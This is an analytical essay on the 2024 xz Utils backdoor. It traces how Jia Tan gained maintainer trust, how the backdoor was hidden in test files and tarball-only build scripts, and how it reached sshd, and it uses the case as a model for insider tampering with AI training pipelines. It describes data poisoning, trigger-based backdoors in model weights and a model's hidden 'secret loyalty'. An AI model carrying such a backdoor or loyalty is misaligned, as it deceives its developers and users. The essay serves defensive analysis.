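# The 2024 xz Utils Backdoor as a Model of Patient Insider Tampering

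## Background: xz, the software around it, and how AI models are trained

The xz Utils backdoor was a hidden function in a small compression package that nearly every Linux system includes. Someone using the name Jia Tan added it after more than two years of useful work on the project. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which draws on public mailing lists and project records, Jia Tan made a first, harmless contribution in October 2021 and could alter the project's files directly by the end of December 2022. Jia Tan then published two backdoored releases, version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and version 5.6.1 on 9 March. On an affected server, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins had become half a second slower, traced the delay to xz and published his findings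 on 29 March, about five weeks after the first backdoored release. Linux distributors went back to older versions. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name Jia Tan.

A backdoor is a hidden function that gives its author access or influence that the system's owner did not grant. It usually stays idle until its trigger occurs. A trigger is the input or condition that activates the backdoor, and in xz it was a hidden command that the attacker sent at the start of a login session. Without the trigger, a system with a backdoor behaves normally or almost normally. The slower logins that the xz backdoor caused were a side effect, a measurable change that tampering causes but its author did not want.

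### The project and its maintainer

XZ Utils consists mainly of xz, a command-line tool that compresses and decompresses files, and liblzma, which the XZ Utils documentation describes as a general-purpose compression library. Other programs load liblzma to do the same job themselves. Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format with some help between 2005 and 2008. According to Cox, it compresses files to about 70% of the size that gzip, the older standard tool, could reach, and it became a common choice for packing source code and Linux kernel images. Collin maintained the software, and in June 2022 he reminded the project's mailing list that it was "an unpaid hobby project".

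Collin was the project's maintainer, meaning he could accept changes to the software and publish its releases. A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them, and each recorded change is called a commit. Outsiders can propose changes by sending patches, which a maintainer reviews and then accepts or declines. Commit access is the right to make changes directly, without another person's review unless the project's rules require it. Jia Tan obtained commit access from Collin through good work and some outside pressure, which probably came from sock puppets (false identities that make one party's wishes look like other people's).

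Most people who build xz use a release tarball, an archive of source files that a maintainer publishes, rather than the repository. For C programs of this kind, the two usually don't match. Cox explains why in a companion piece, *The xz attack shell script*. A tool named autoconf generates a script that configures the build for a particular machine, and projects usually add that script and its supporting files only to the tarball. A few extra files in a tarball therefore look normal, and one of the extra files in xz 5.6.0 contained the instructions that installed the backdoor.

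In *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin, who posts as Larhzu, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed the tarballs of both bad releases. The signatures were genuine and showed who had packed the archives, but such signatures cannot show that the contents match the public history.

### From a compression library to a login server

Administrators connect to Linux servers over the network using the SSH protocol. The server program that handles these connections is sshd, usually the OpenSSH version. It must process data from strangers before verifying their identity, which makes it one of the most valuable targets on the machine. OpenSSH itself does not use the compression library liblzma. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced the link between them to the Linux distributions, the organisations that assemble thousands of separate programs into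 an installable operating system.

The path has four steps:

1. On most Linux systems a program named systemd starts and supervises the other services. It works best if a service reports when it is ready for connections.
2. OpenSSH did not send such a report, so Debian, Fedora and others patched sshd to send one. The patch used libsystemd, a library that comes with systemd and has a ready-made function for the purpose.
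3. libsystemd also has code for reading systemd's log files, which can be in several compressed formats. For that it needed liblzma.
4. When a program loads a library, the operating system loads whatever that library needs as well, all into the same process. A compression library that sshd had no use for thus sat in sshd's memory, and its code could run there with sshd's powers.

None of these steps looks careless on its own. A systemd developer who signs as Zbyszek (2024) told a Fedora mailing list that the team wanted all log files to stay readable, regardless of their age or the machine they came from. Systemd could already load a library only when needed, but the team had reserved this for large libraries, and compression libraries are small and have no further dependencies. The header of the sshd patch, which appears in Ubuntu's review of the later replacement, lists Michael Biebl of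 Debian and the date 21 December 2015, almost six years before Jia Tan's first email, so this path already existed when the attack was planned.

The distributions carried the patch themselves for years. On the day of the disclosure, cjwatson (2024) gave the usual explanation in *A backdoor in xz*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN: OpenSSH's developers come from the BSD family of operating systems, have no interest in systemd, and would never accept the patch. Five days later, on 3 April, Damien Miller of OpenSSH wrote a version that sends the same report without libsystemd, and OpenSSH's *Call for testing* for version 9.8 lists it among the changes. The whole library had never been necessary for this task. dmueller made the same complaint about openSUSE's patch in *openssh*, a bug report at that distribution, because the patch pulled in libsystemd and all its dependencies to send one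 notification.

The attack therefore affected only some Linux distributions. Cox names Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora among the systems whose sshd loaded liblzma, and Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS among those that did not modify sshd. In *The xz package has been backdoored* (2024), Arch Linux first told users to upgrade immediately, and later added that, to its knowledge, the malicious code had never reached its binaries, because the build script inserted it only into packages built the way Debian or Fedora builds them. An Arch user could have had a compromised release installed for a month without having the backdoor.

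On 29 February 2024, five days after the first bad release, a contributor proposed that libsystemd load liblzma on demand instead of linking it in the ordinary way. The systemd team accepted the change on 5 March, and Cox believes that it would have defeated the attack. He also reports a guess by Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, that the attacker knew of the plan and hurried. The plan had come up in discussion twice in late January, so the guess is possible, but no public evidence confirms it or rules it out. Phoronix's *Systemd 256-rc1 Brings A Huge Number Of New Features* presents the wider move to on-demand loading as a response to the xz backdoor. For liblzma this is wrong, because the systemd team had made the change more than three weeks before the backdoor was discovered.

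### How a release reaches the servers that matter

After an attacker publishes a bad tarball, each distribution still has to pick it up, build it and pass it through its release stages before it reaches servers. The xz attacker needed the backdoor to go undetected at every stage.

Debian's stages are the best documented. According to the Debian Handbook's *Lifecycle of a Release*, a new version of a package first goes into unstable, the collection for people who want recent software and accept some breakage. Every day, a program moves packages from unstable into testing if they meet the criteria on Debian's page for developers: the package has spent 10, 5 or 2 days in unstable, depending on the urgency of the upload; builds on every type of processor it built on before; has no serious new bugs; and breaks nothing already in testing. Stable, the version that careful administrators put on servers,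 is a copy of testing made at a moment the release manager chooses, after a freeze in which each update needs approval. A new stable version appears roughly every two years.

These criteria catch accidental faults, because a waiting period works when users notice a problem and report it. A backdoor with no visible effects produces no reports. By Cox's dates, Debian added xz 5.6.0 to unstable on 26 February 2024, uploaded a revised package on 28 February, and moved it to testing on 5 March, six days after the revision. That was an ordinary pace, since Debian's package tracker shows that a clean version of xz also took six days to make the same move in October 2025.

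Debian had released a stable version in June 2023, so the next was due around the middle of 2025. *xz-utils security update* (Bonaccorso, 2024), the Debian advisory of 29 March, reported that no stable versions were known to be affected, only testing, unstable and a third collection, experimental. The advisory counts packages as compromised from an upload on 1 February, which by Cox's dates was three weeks before the hidden files entered the repository. That looks like caution on Debian's part, since Freund and Collin both name only 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 as affected.

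Other distributions were closer to release. Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04, a version with years of support that many servers run, were both due in April 2024. Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer about an update three days after publishing 5.6.0 and filed a request with Ubuntu on 28 March, the day before the disclosure. Red Hat (2024), which sells the Fedora-based Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), found affected packages in the Fedora 40 beta and in Rawhide, Fedora's development version, though it believed that the malicious code had not taken effect in the Fedora 40 builds. No version of RHEL had the affected packages, but the next major version, RHEL 10, probably would have. A developer commenting under LWN's *How the XZ backdoor works* (2024) pointed out that RHEL 10 descended from Fedora 40 and would have taken xz 5.6.1 from it. So the attacker needed the backdoor to go unnoticed for a few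 more weeks to reach servers running Ubuntu, and for more than a year to reach those running Debian.

### How developers train an AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The weights determine what the model writes in response to any input. Training sets them gradually, without anyone entering them by hand, and no one can read the model's intentions from them the way a programmer reads source code.

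The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model is given a vast body of text, much of it from the public web, and has to predict each fragment from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training code adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more likely. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use, so developers turn it into a product through post-training. They show the model examples of good answers, then set it tasks, score its attempts and adjust the weights to favour whatever scored well. Whatever does the scoring is called a grader, and it can be a person, a program that runs tests on the model's code, or another model with written instructions. If a grader is faulty, the model learns whatever the grader scores highly, including behaviour nobody meant to reward.

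Training data is everything the model learns from at any stage, including web text, example answers and tasks. The training pipeline is the data, code, graders and machines that turn a design into a finished model. Different people work on different parts of the pipeline. Companies divide this work differently, and on a small team one engineer may handle several parts.

| Part of the pipeline | What a change to it can affect | Who can usually make one |
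|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | What the model knows and imitates | Data engineers who collect and filter text; firms that supply text; indirectly, anyone who publishes on the web |
| Training code | How every example changes the weights | Research and infrastructure engineers |
| Post-training examples | How the model answers and what it refuses | Researchers who select them; contractors who write them |
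| Tasks and graders | What behaviour the model learns to favour | Researchers; outside firms that build tasks |
| Stored weights | The finished model itself | Engineers who run storage and deployment |

AI agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks, can hold some of the same permissions when a company lets them write code or prepare data.

One way to tamper with a training pipeline is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. That would be a backdoor in the model's weights rather than in software, with the phrase as its trigger. A secret loyalty is broader. It is a model's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a party its developer has not approved. It does not need a trigger phrase, and the model might act on it whenever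 it judged the moment was right. One defence against both is a provenance record, a tamper-evident account of where a file, dataset or model came from and who changed it.

### What makes an insider patient

An insider is a person, account or AI agent with legitimate access to a system. In patient insider tampering, an attacker intends from the start to make a hidden harmful change, and does real, useful work over a long period to gain the trust and access needed to make it.

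A thief who steals an account uses trust that somebody else earned. The owner may notice a strange login or a message they never wrote, and a new password can end the attack. A bribed or threatened employee earned that trust honestly, so even a perfect check at hiring would have found nothing, and the sign to look for is a later change in the person's circumstances. An outside poisoner has no access. They can publish text where a developer's web crawler will probably collect it, but they cannot influence whether the developer filters it out, how often the model trains on it, or how post-training later changes its effect. A patient insider can influence all of those, watch how colleagues check the work, and answer their questions when something looks odd.

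Jia Tan could have been an attacker from the start, an honest volunteer who was later bribed, or one whose account was stolen. Freund considered a stolen account in his first message. Given several weeks of activity, he wrote, either the committer was directly involved or someone had badly compromised the committer's system. He thought the second less likely because the same person had been discussing supposed fixes on several mailing lists. A bribe is harder to exclude. An honest volunteer could have taken one in 2023, or handed the account to someone else, and the early patches would look the same. The main evidence against that is the pressure on Collin in the spring and summer of 2022. If the accounts that pushed for a new maintainer belonged to the attacker, as Cox thinks likely, then the plan was under way within months of the first patch, when Jia Tan had no access worth buying.

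## How the attacker became a trusted maintainer

The name Jia Tan first appeared on the xz mailing list on 29 October 2021, with a patch that added an .editorconfig file, which tells programmers' text editors how to indent the project's code and can do almost no harm. A month later Jia Tan sent a fix for a reproducible-build problem, in which building the same source code twice did not produce identical programs. On 7 February 2022 Collin merged the first change that carried Jia Tan's email address, a few extra safety checks in liblzma, and by late April he had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. Cox, whose *Timeline of the xz open source attack* supplies these dates, considers the early patches harmless even in hindsight. Like nearly every new volunteer, Jia Tan gained a reputation for sending patches that worked, but no power over the project.

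The attacker had already used the same GitHub account, JiaT75, to contribute to libarchive, a widely used library for reading archive files. One change in 2021 replaced a text-printing function with a less secure one. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* quotes an Ars Technica passage that calls the change suspicious in retrospect and says no one noticed it at the time. Jerry James wrote to a Fedora mailing list on the day of the disclosure that the account had not committed anything to libarchive since November 2021. That is about when the attacker started contributing to xz, which is also compression-related. The attacker may have been trying out targets, but a beginner who made a clumsy change and then moved on would have left the same record. According to CyberScoop's *Supply chain attack sends shockwaves through open-source community*, the security firm NetRise found the account's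 contributions in at least 180 instances of firmware for network devices and industrial equipment, though nobody had shown that they contained malicious code.

### The emails of 2022

Jia Tan sent another patch on 19 April 2022. Three days later a newcomer who signed as Jigar Kumar complained that patches "spend years on this mailing list". Cox lists five messages from Kumar and two from a second newcomer, Dennis Ens, over the next two months.

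Ens began on 19 May by asking whether anyone still maintained XZ for Java, a separate version of the software that Collin also looked after. Collin apologised the same day for being slow and said that Jia Tan had been helping him off the mailing list and might have a bigger role in future, since his own resources were too limited. On 7 June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer and that the current one had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues, among other things, had limited what he could do. He also reminded the list that he was not paid for the work. Six days later Kumar told him that he was choking his own repository.

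Ens wrote again on 21 June. He said he was sorry about Collin's mental health, then told him that "the community desires more" and suggested that he hand over either the C or the Java version. The next day Kumar publicly asked Jia Tan why he couldn't commit the waiting patch himself. On 29 June Collin announced that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was under way.

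Most people who have studied these emails think that Kumar and Ens were sock puppets. In *Validating tarballs against git repositories*, a discussion among Debian developers, Lucas (2024) called Kumar "a likely fake person" and found Ens's message of 21 June suspicious on a second reading. The journalist Brian Krebs, whom Cox cites, found that many of the email addresses had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* reports that the accounts using Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, had encryption keys created on the day of the user's first post or a few days before. This is weaker evidence than a registration date, because a user can generate a new key for an old address. Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation who uses only that name,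 told the outlet that the accounts fitted the usual pattern of coordinated fakes, but that coincidence was also possible.

The two accounts that complained were probably sock puppets, although this is an inference from their behaviour and no public technical evidence connects them. They appeared within a month of each other, left no other trace, and both urged Collin to hand over part of his work when Jia Tan was the obvious candidate to take it. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* describes a project that had depended for years on one person's spare time, where development was sometimes slow and other people's patches often languished, so an impatient user could have written any of the seven messages. An annoyed stranger with a new address would explain one such account fairly well, but two are harder to explain that way.

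The Intercept reports that Ens fell silent for nearly two years and returned around the time the attacker installed most of the backdoor, still pressing for faster updates. On the mailing list itself, though, his questions of 5 March 2024 were mild. He asked when the next release of the Java version would come and why it compressed files more slowly than the C version. These questions could have served to keep Collin busy with Java while Jia Tan handled the C releases, but someone who used the Java version might well have asked the same things.

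The effect of the pressure is also less certain than most accounts suggest. Cox writes that it worked, and Jia Tan did get the role, but Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, nearly three weeks before anyone on the list called for a new maintainer. On 29 June he also wrote that he had long been thinking about adding a co-maintainer or passing the projects on entirely. The emails may have hurried a decision he was already close to making, and they probably made it harder for him to wait and see. The help he received off the list did most to convince him that Jia Tan was the right person, but those conversations are not public.

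In a message that Lucas quotes, Russ Allbery of Debian wrote that Collin, the xz maintainer, had tried to follow exactly the advice the community gives overloaded maintainers: to find someone to share the work, and not to hold everything up because they can't check every detail themselves.

### From helper to maintainer

Over the next year and a half, Jia Tan gained more control over the project in steps, each of which also had an ordinary explanation. The dates in this table come from Cox.

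| Date | Step | What it gave Jia Tan | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2022 | Posts the plan for version 5.4.0 to the list | A public voice on the project's behalf | A helper takes on coordination |
| 28 October 2022 | Joins the project's organisation on GitHub | Nothing yet, but maintainer access requires it | Routine for a future co-maintainer |
| 30 November 2022 | Collin replaces his own address for bug reports with one that reaches them both | A copy of every report, as soon as it arrives | Two maintainers share the post |
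| 30 December 2022 | Merges a batch of changes directly | Commit access | The bigger role Collin had announced in June |
| 18 March 2023 | Builds and publishes version 5.4.2 | Control over the contents of a release tarball | Releases are tedious, and someone has to make them |
| 20 March 2023 | Redirects reports from oss-fuzz, Google's service that feeds programs random input to find faults | First sight of faults that automated testing turns up | Whoever makes the releases fixes the faults |
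| 19 January 2024 | Moves the project's website to GitHub | Control over what visitors read and download links they follow | Editing becomes simpler |

The March 2023 release mattered most, because whoever makes the tarball can add files that are never in the public repository, and the attack eventually used this method. The redirected reports also mattered, because if tampering caused a fault and somebody reported it, the attacker could read the report first and respond with an explanation and a fix.

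Collin writes on his page about the incident that only he ever had access to the main tukaani.org website and the repositories on his own server. Jia Tan could reach only what was on GitHub, including the project's web page at xz.tukaani.org. This limited the damage once the backdoor became public. GitHub suspended both accounts and did not restore Collin's until 2 April 2024, but he could still remove the web address that pointed to Jia Tan's page, stop the shared mailbox from forwarding to Jia Tan, and move the projects back to their previous location.

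By then Collin trusted Jia Tan with more than xz itself. On 20 March 2024, nine days before the disclosure, Collin submitted *MAINTAINERS*, a patch to the file that lists who looks after each part of the Linux kernel. He added an entry for the kernel's small version of xz, wrote that Jia Tan was now the other maintainer, and listed Jia Tan as the patch's reviewer. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant any harm and thinks he was tidying up. He also points out that a recognised route for sending xz changes to the kernel would have been useful to Jia Tan later.

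Sources disagree about some of the dates. Evan Boehs's *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* puts Jia Tan's first merge on 7 January 2023, a week after Cox does, but the difference is unimportant. The date of Jia Tan's first release matters more, because that is when Jia Tan gained control over tarballs. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, date that release to 13 December 2022, three months before Cox does. They may mean version 5.4.0, which Jia Tan had helped to plan for that month. Cox lists 5.4.2 as Jia Tan's first release and 5.4.1, from January 2023, as Collin's last. Collin says that whoever made a tarball also signed it, so the signature on the December release would show whether Jia Tan made it.

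The same two researchers write that Jia Tan created the GitHub organisation on 12 December 2022 and so owned it. This is hard to reconcile with Cox's record, in which Jia Tan joined an existing organisation six weeks earlier. The published accounts don't settle whether Jia Tan owned the organisation. Ownership affects how complete the takeover was, because an owner can decide who else has access.

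### What the full record looks like

Przymus and Durieux wanted to examine the attacker's whole public record instead of the suspicious moments that earlier accounts had picked out. They collected 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events (such as bug reports and code reviews) and 307 mailing-list messages. They also checked 62 email addresses against Have I Been Pwned, a service that shows whether an address has appeared in a data leak. They labelled the emails, reviews and discussions by hand, and used a program to sort 91,263 changed lines from the commits into code, documentation, tests and translations.

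Documentation and translations made up most of Jia Tan's contribution, with far less source code. In 2022 Jia Tan mainly wrote code, in 2023 mainly maintained translations, automated tests and the build system, and in early 2024 returned to code. The researchers suspect that many of the translations came from machine translation or other projects, because they covered more languages than one person was likely to know. Jia Tan also ran a grammar checker over the documentation and fixed warnings from the build tools. Jobs like these are easy to find, need little discussion and keep a contributor's name appearing regularly in the project's history. Meanwhile, Jia Tan answered users and announced releases more actively than Collin did.

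Counting lines exaggerates the share of translation work, though. In a random sample of Jia Tan's commits that another researcher posted in April 2024, two updates to the Spanish translation each changed more than 300 lines, while several fixes to the code changed fewer than ten. Counting commits or hours might have given a different balance, but either way, most of what Jia Tan did was dull and useful.

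Only eight commits were malicious, less than 1% of those in the dataset. Collin's page also gives eight as the number of commits he would have had to drop to remove the malicious files from the project's history. Someone who picked 50 commits from the dataset at random and checked each one perfectly would still have had about a two-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong.

Przymus and Durieux list some things that look odd in retrospect. Jia Tan's expertise seemed to grow very quickly, Jia Tan spent a disproportionate amount of time on the project, and Jia Tan proposed early on to replace the test framework with their own library. The researchers conclude that a keen and skilled volunteer often looks the same. Such people also learn fast, work long hours, want to modernise everything and take over chores that a tired maintainer is glad to lose. These traits are the only warning a maintainer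 has, but treating them as one will drive away the best help on offer. The researchers don't claim to have a test that separates attackers from genuine volunteers, and they admit that hindsight may have affected how they interpreted the attacker's motives.

The study has no comparison group, which is a more serious weakness than hindsight. Finding out whether Jia Tan's record was unusual would require the same analysis of many honest contributors who became maintainers. For example, in the phase that included the pressure emails, eight new people joined 29 earlier participants on the mailing list, and six of the eight were active only in that phase. Some of the six may have been further sock puppets. But people may often write to a small project once or twice and then leave, in which case we can learn little from the disappearance of Kumar and Ens. The study also lacks Collin's private conversations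 with Jia Tan and the complete history of the project's chat channel, where much of the trust was probably built.

Some of the paper's details need correcting. It says that the attacker was involved for 2.6 years, but its own dates, 29 October 2021 to 28 March 2024, span two years and five months. It dates the first backdoor commit to 22 January 2024, while Cox writes that Jia Tan added the hidden program files to the repository on 23 February, the day before the first bad release. Cox's date is safer because he says what the commit contained and the paper does not. The paper also says that Jia Tan seems not to have used commit access for the attack, which can't be quite right if eight malicious commits entered the repository. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that Jia Tan never rewrote the project's history. Collin looked for forced rewrites of the main branches on GitHub and found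 none.

### Who was behind the name

Many security specialists concluded within days that a government was responsible. According to CyberScoop, they cited the years-long operation, the complex code, and several personas who seemed to work together and whose email addresses turned up nowhere else. CyberScoop also notes that many known attacks through open-source packages aimed to make money, often by planting cryptocurrency miners. Spending more than two years on xz without any income fits someone whose employer was paying for the time.

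All of this evidence is indirect. Criminal groups and some individuals also have the patience and skill the attack required. Fake email accounts are free, and a single determined programmer could have done the visible work on xz in the evenings. Access to servers around the world would also have been worth a lot of money to anyone willing to sell it. Molly told The Intercept that there was no indication yet whether a state, a hacking group, a rogue developer or some combination was responsible. A state is the most likely of these, but the case for it rests on what the attack resembles and does not point to any particular state.

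Attempts to link Jia Tan to a country relied mainly on the timestamps in the project's history. Git, the program that keeps this history, records when the author wrote each change and when someone added it to the repository, along with the time zone set on the computer. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, a post to the public security mailing list oss-security, counted the time zones on commits that named Jia Tan as author. There were 676 at UTC+8, the time in China and several neighbouring countries, 10 at UTC+3 and 4 at UTC+2. The UTC+3 commits were made in summer and the UTC+2 commits in winter, so Colomar looked for a country with that seasonal clock change and suggested Israel. He speculated that Jia Tan was an agent who lived in China and sometimes travelled to headquarters. Two timestamps from different zones were only an hour and a half apart,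 too short for a flight, which made him think that at least two people shared the account.

The explanation turned out to be mundane. Hess replied the same day that Collin had added many of the odd commits to the repository himself, and that they appeared to be patches he had applied from email, which would give them his usual time zone. Colomar accepted that this was possible but noted four recent commits at UTC+2 that Jia Tan had added. Two days later, Colomar found that Jia Tan had copied these from Collin's commits with an option that reuses the author's time as the commit time. One copy matched Collin's original to the second. Colomar called the clue "a red herring" and concluded that everything Jia Tan did had been at UTC+8. Bachmeyer, who had supplied the script that exposed the mistake, said the clue had already received quite a bit of press.

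The correction also weakens a similar argument from two other researchers, Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger. According to CyberScoop, they placed Jia Tan in Eastern Europe partly because of inconsistent time zones and partly because Jia Tan had worked on Chinese national holidays. If the time zone inconsistencies came from the same commits, only the holiday work remains, and it is weak evidence because many people program on their days off.

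Bachmeyer had tried to avoid the problem by ignoring the time zones and using only the absolute time of each commit, which he thought was harder to fake convincingly. About 85% of Jia Tan's commits fell within the five hours after noon UTC, or about 91% if he excluded 2024. He interpreted the sharp start and end as office hours. He also argued against Israel, because Jia Tan often worked late on Friday, during the Jewish Sabbath, and mostly took Sundays off. But the hours best fitted an office day in a band of time zones that covers little besides Atlantic islands and the eastern edge of South America, which he thought was an unlikely base. He wrote that he was not yet fully confident in his analysis. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) interpreted the same noon start as 8 a.m. on the east coast of the United States.

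In UTC+8, the time zone Jia Tan claimed, those five hours run from 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. Bachmeyer took this as a sign that the zone was false, since few offices work then. But volunteers with day jobs do, so the pattern fits a real hobbyist in East Asia as well as an attacker who wanted to look like one. In a message that Colomar quotes, the list's moderator raised the more basic objection that anyone can fake a time zone, and nobody can reliably tell which of these zones, if any, was real. He also doubted that knowing the country would help much, because developers have to protect every project, whoever the attackers are.

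The number of people involved is just as uncertain. Hackaday's writer believed more than one developer used the name Jia Tan, but Colomar's evidence for that failed along with the time-zone evidence. Collin knows more than anyone about how Jia Tan behaved in private. He has said he is writing an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, but doesn't want to estimate when it will be ready.

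It is also unclear whether "Hans Jansen" was part of the plan. In June 2023 someone using that name sent two patches that made xz choose the fastest version of a checksum function at startup. The patches used a feature called ifunc, which the backdoor later used as its way in. Collin merged the patches and reworked the last one himself, and Jia Tan merged the result. Two weeks later Jia Tan switched ifunc off in Google's automated tests, saying it clashed with a tool that detects memory errors. Cox thinks this change may have been innocent. Przymus and Durieux say it remains unclear whether the patches were a genuine improvement or part of the attack. The code alone is not enough to tell, because a real optimisation would look the same.

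Jansen's later behaviour is better evidence. After supplying the feature that the backdoor needed, Jansen vanished, then reappeared on 25 March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the second backdoored release. Cox could find no other trace of Jansen online, and Richard Jones of Red Hat wrote that neither "Jia Tan" nor "Hans Jansen" was likely to be a real name. Many honest programmers use pseudonyms, so that alone proves little. But given this behaviour, Jansen was probably working with Jia Tan, or was the same person.

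## How the backdoor worked and why reviewers did not see it

The backdoor consisted of compiled code and the scripts that inserted it into liblzma while someone was building xz. Three groups had a chance to notice it. Reviewers read changes in the repository, which never contained the complete backdoor. Packagers, who turn a release into a package for their distribution, had all of it, but in scrambled form. Testers build and run the software, but many of them ran copies of xz that did not contain the backdoor.

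### Test files that nobody could read

Jia Tan hid the backdoor's machine code among the project's test files because it would have attracted attention among the C source files. A compression library needs both valid and damaged test files to check that it unpacks good data correctly and rejects bad data safely. A commit on 23 February 2024 added the two test files that contained the backdoor.

*The xz attack shell script* analyses both files. The file labelled corrupt held a short script. Jia Tan had compressed the script and then swapped a few byte values, such as tabs and spaces, so the file really was corrupt. Swapping them back repaired it. The other file, labelled good and large, decompressed normally, but the useful material lay in two-kilobyte pieces with a kilobyte of padding before each. Joined together, the pieces gave a second, much longer script and the encrypted backdoor, which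 was a little under 89 kilobytes of machine code once unpacked.

A reviewer would have seen two new binary files with ordinary names. They looked like gibberish in an editor, but that was expected in this directory. According to its README, developers had made many of the files by hand, so there was "no better 'source code' than the files themselves". That text was there before Jia Tan arrived. A packager received the same files and had the same reason to leave them alone.

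The xz test suite did run on the files that hid the backdoor, although most accounts say it did not. Freund wrote that no test in version 5.6.0 used them, but Collin later went through Jia Tan's commits one by one and published his notes on Tukaani, the project's website. He points out that the test script picks up files by name pattern, so any file added with a matching name gets a decompression test. Such a test can only check that xz accepts a good file and rejects a bad one, so it would not detect the extra contents.

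Jia Tan had done some of the preparation a month earlier. In his notes, Collin identifies a January 2024 commit as the first that prepared for the backdoor, which probably explains why Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to 22 January. In another January commit, Jia Tan changed backdoor material, using a remark Collin had made about a compression setting as a pretext.

### The file that existed only in the release

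Collin writes on his page about the incident that the test files were harmless without the code that activated them, which never entered the repository. Jia Tan put that code in the tarballs of 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, in a build file named build-to-host.m4.

Gnulib, a collection of code and build files that many free-software projects copy from, has a genuine file of that name. Funk (2024), replying to Freund's message on the oss-security list, compared the two and thought the attacker had copied Gnulib's version and altered it, hoping nobody would notice. The altered copy had a higher version number, a newer copyright year and fewer than 30 extra lines, in the same cryptic style as the rest. Cox calls the changes "fairly plausible". The new lines searched all the source files for a pattern of hash signs and letters that only the "corrupt" file contained, so they did not need to name a test file.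 They then undid the byte swap, decompressed the script with the copy of xz already on the build machine, and ran it.

The altered file was in the release but not in the repository, so a reviewer of the repository could not have found it. A packager could have, but the file's presence would not have seemed suspicious because, according to Collin's notes, the standard tools normally add it to a release. To find the tampering, the packager would have had to compare the file line by line with Gnulib's copy. A tester who ran the build saw ordinary output.

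LWN describes how xz, like many similar projects, offered several versions of each release, including an archive that GitHub generated automatically from the repository. Packagers could have used that archive, which was clean, but it had no developer signature. Jia Tan's hand-made archives were signed, so packagers who followed good security practice and insisted on signed source got the backdoor.

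Many packages besides xz were built from such tarballs. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) examined roughly 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on most. Only 10 used the automatic archive directly. The researchers could not determine where the source came from for nine packages, and the rest relied on tarballs that developers had uploaded separately or distributed some other way. So for most of these packages, Debian builds from files that are not quite the same as those people can review in public.

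When Jia Tan prepared version 5.4.5, Collin noticed that the files in the tarball had the wrong owner numbers and permissions. The simplest explanation was that Jia Tan had run the wrong packaging command, but according to Collin's notes, Jia Tan would not admit this, even though doing so would have ended the questions. Collin compared the tarball with one he made himself, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for 5.6.0 would probably have shown a changed build-to-host.m4, but it might also have shown harmless differences in other generated files, because those depend on the tool versions each person has installed.

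Collin has since checked five earlier releases that Jia Tan packed, 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6, and found nothing malicious. He says that he made and signed the 5.4.2 tarball himself, although Jia Tan signed the matching Git tag. Jia Tan's control over tarballs therefore began one release later than Cox's timeline suggests.

### A change that only some builds received

The second script ran at the end of configuration, the stage when the build adapts to a particular machine. It first checked a long list of conditions, which Cox sets out. The machine had to be running Linux on an x86-64 processor, the type in most servers. The build had to use the GNU compiler and linker, produce a shared library and have ifunc switched on. The script also looked for either Debian's packaging files or a setting present when building an RPM package, the format Fedora and Red Hat use. If a check failed, the script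 stopped without an error message.

If every check passed, the script added lines to the Makefile, the file of instructions that the rest of the build follows. It put them in separate places and gave them names similar to those nearby. When the build reached liblzma, those lines ran the script again. This time it unpacked the compiled backdoor, compiled a slightly edited copy of a real xz source file and merged the two. It recorded the original file's name in the debugging information, so an engineer tracing the code would find the genuine source. Then it deleted its temporary files.

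A reviewer who built xz from the repository got a clean library. A tester who compiled the bad tarball by hand did too, because the script inserted the backdoor only when it found packaging files. Freund thought this restriction was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. A packager's build did include the backdoor, but the library still compressed and decompressed files correctly, and few packagers examine the machine code of programs they build from source they trust.

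The scripts had flaws. In 5.6.1 the attacker added another check for Linux, but it did nothing because some spaces were missing. The scripts also depended on the exact names of certain source files, and Collin renamed one of them on 11 January 2024. Cox suspects that this broke a version of the backdoor that was still in development. According to Collin's notes, Jia Tan had disliked his reorganisation of this code but came to accept it that month. That dislike is consistent with an attacker protecting unfinished work, but any programmer might object to someone else moving their code around.

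### Into sshd before the table locked

When a program such as sshd starts, the system's dynamic loader loads its libraries and writes the addresses of their functions into a table. The program looks up the address there each time it calls one of those functions, so anyone who can change an entry can redirect the call. Distributions therefore build sshd so that the loader fills in the whole table at startup and then makes it read-only.

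Ifunc let the backdoor run before that happened. With ifunc, a library can offer several versions of one function, along with a small routine called a resolver that picks the best version for the processor. The loader runs resolvers while it is still filling in the table. The resolvers in xz chose a version by checking which features the processor supported. The backdoor replaced that check with a call to its own code, which returned the correct result and also ran other instructions.

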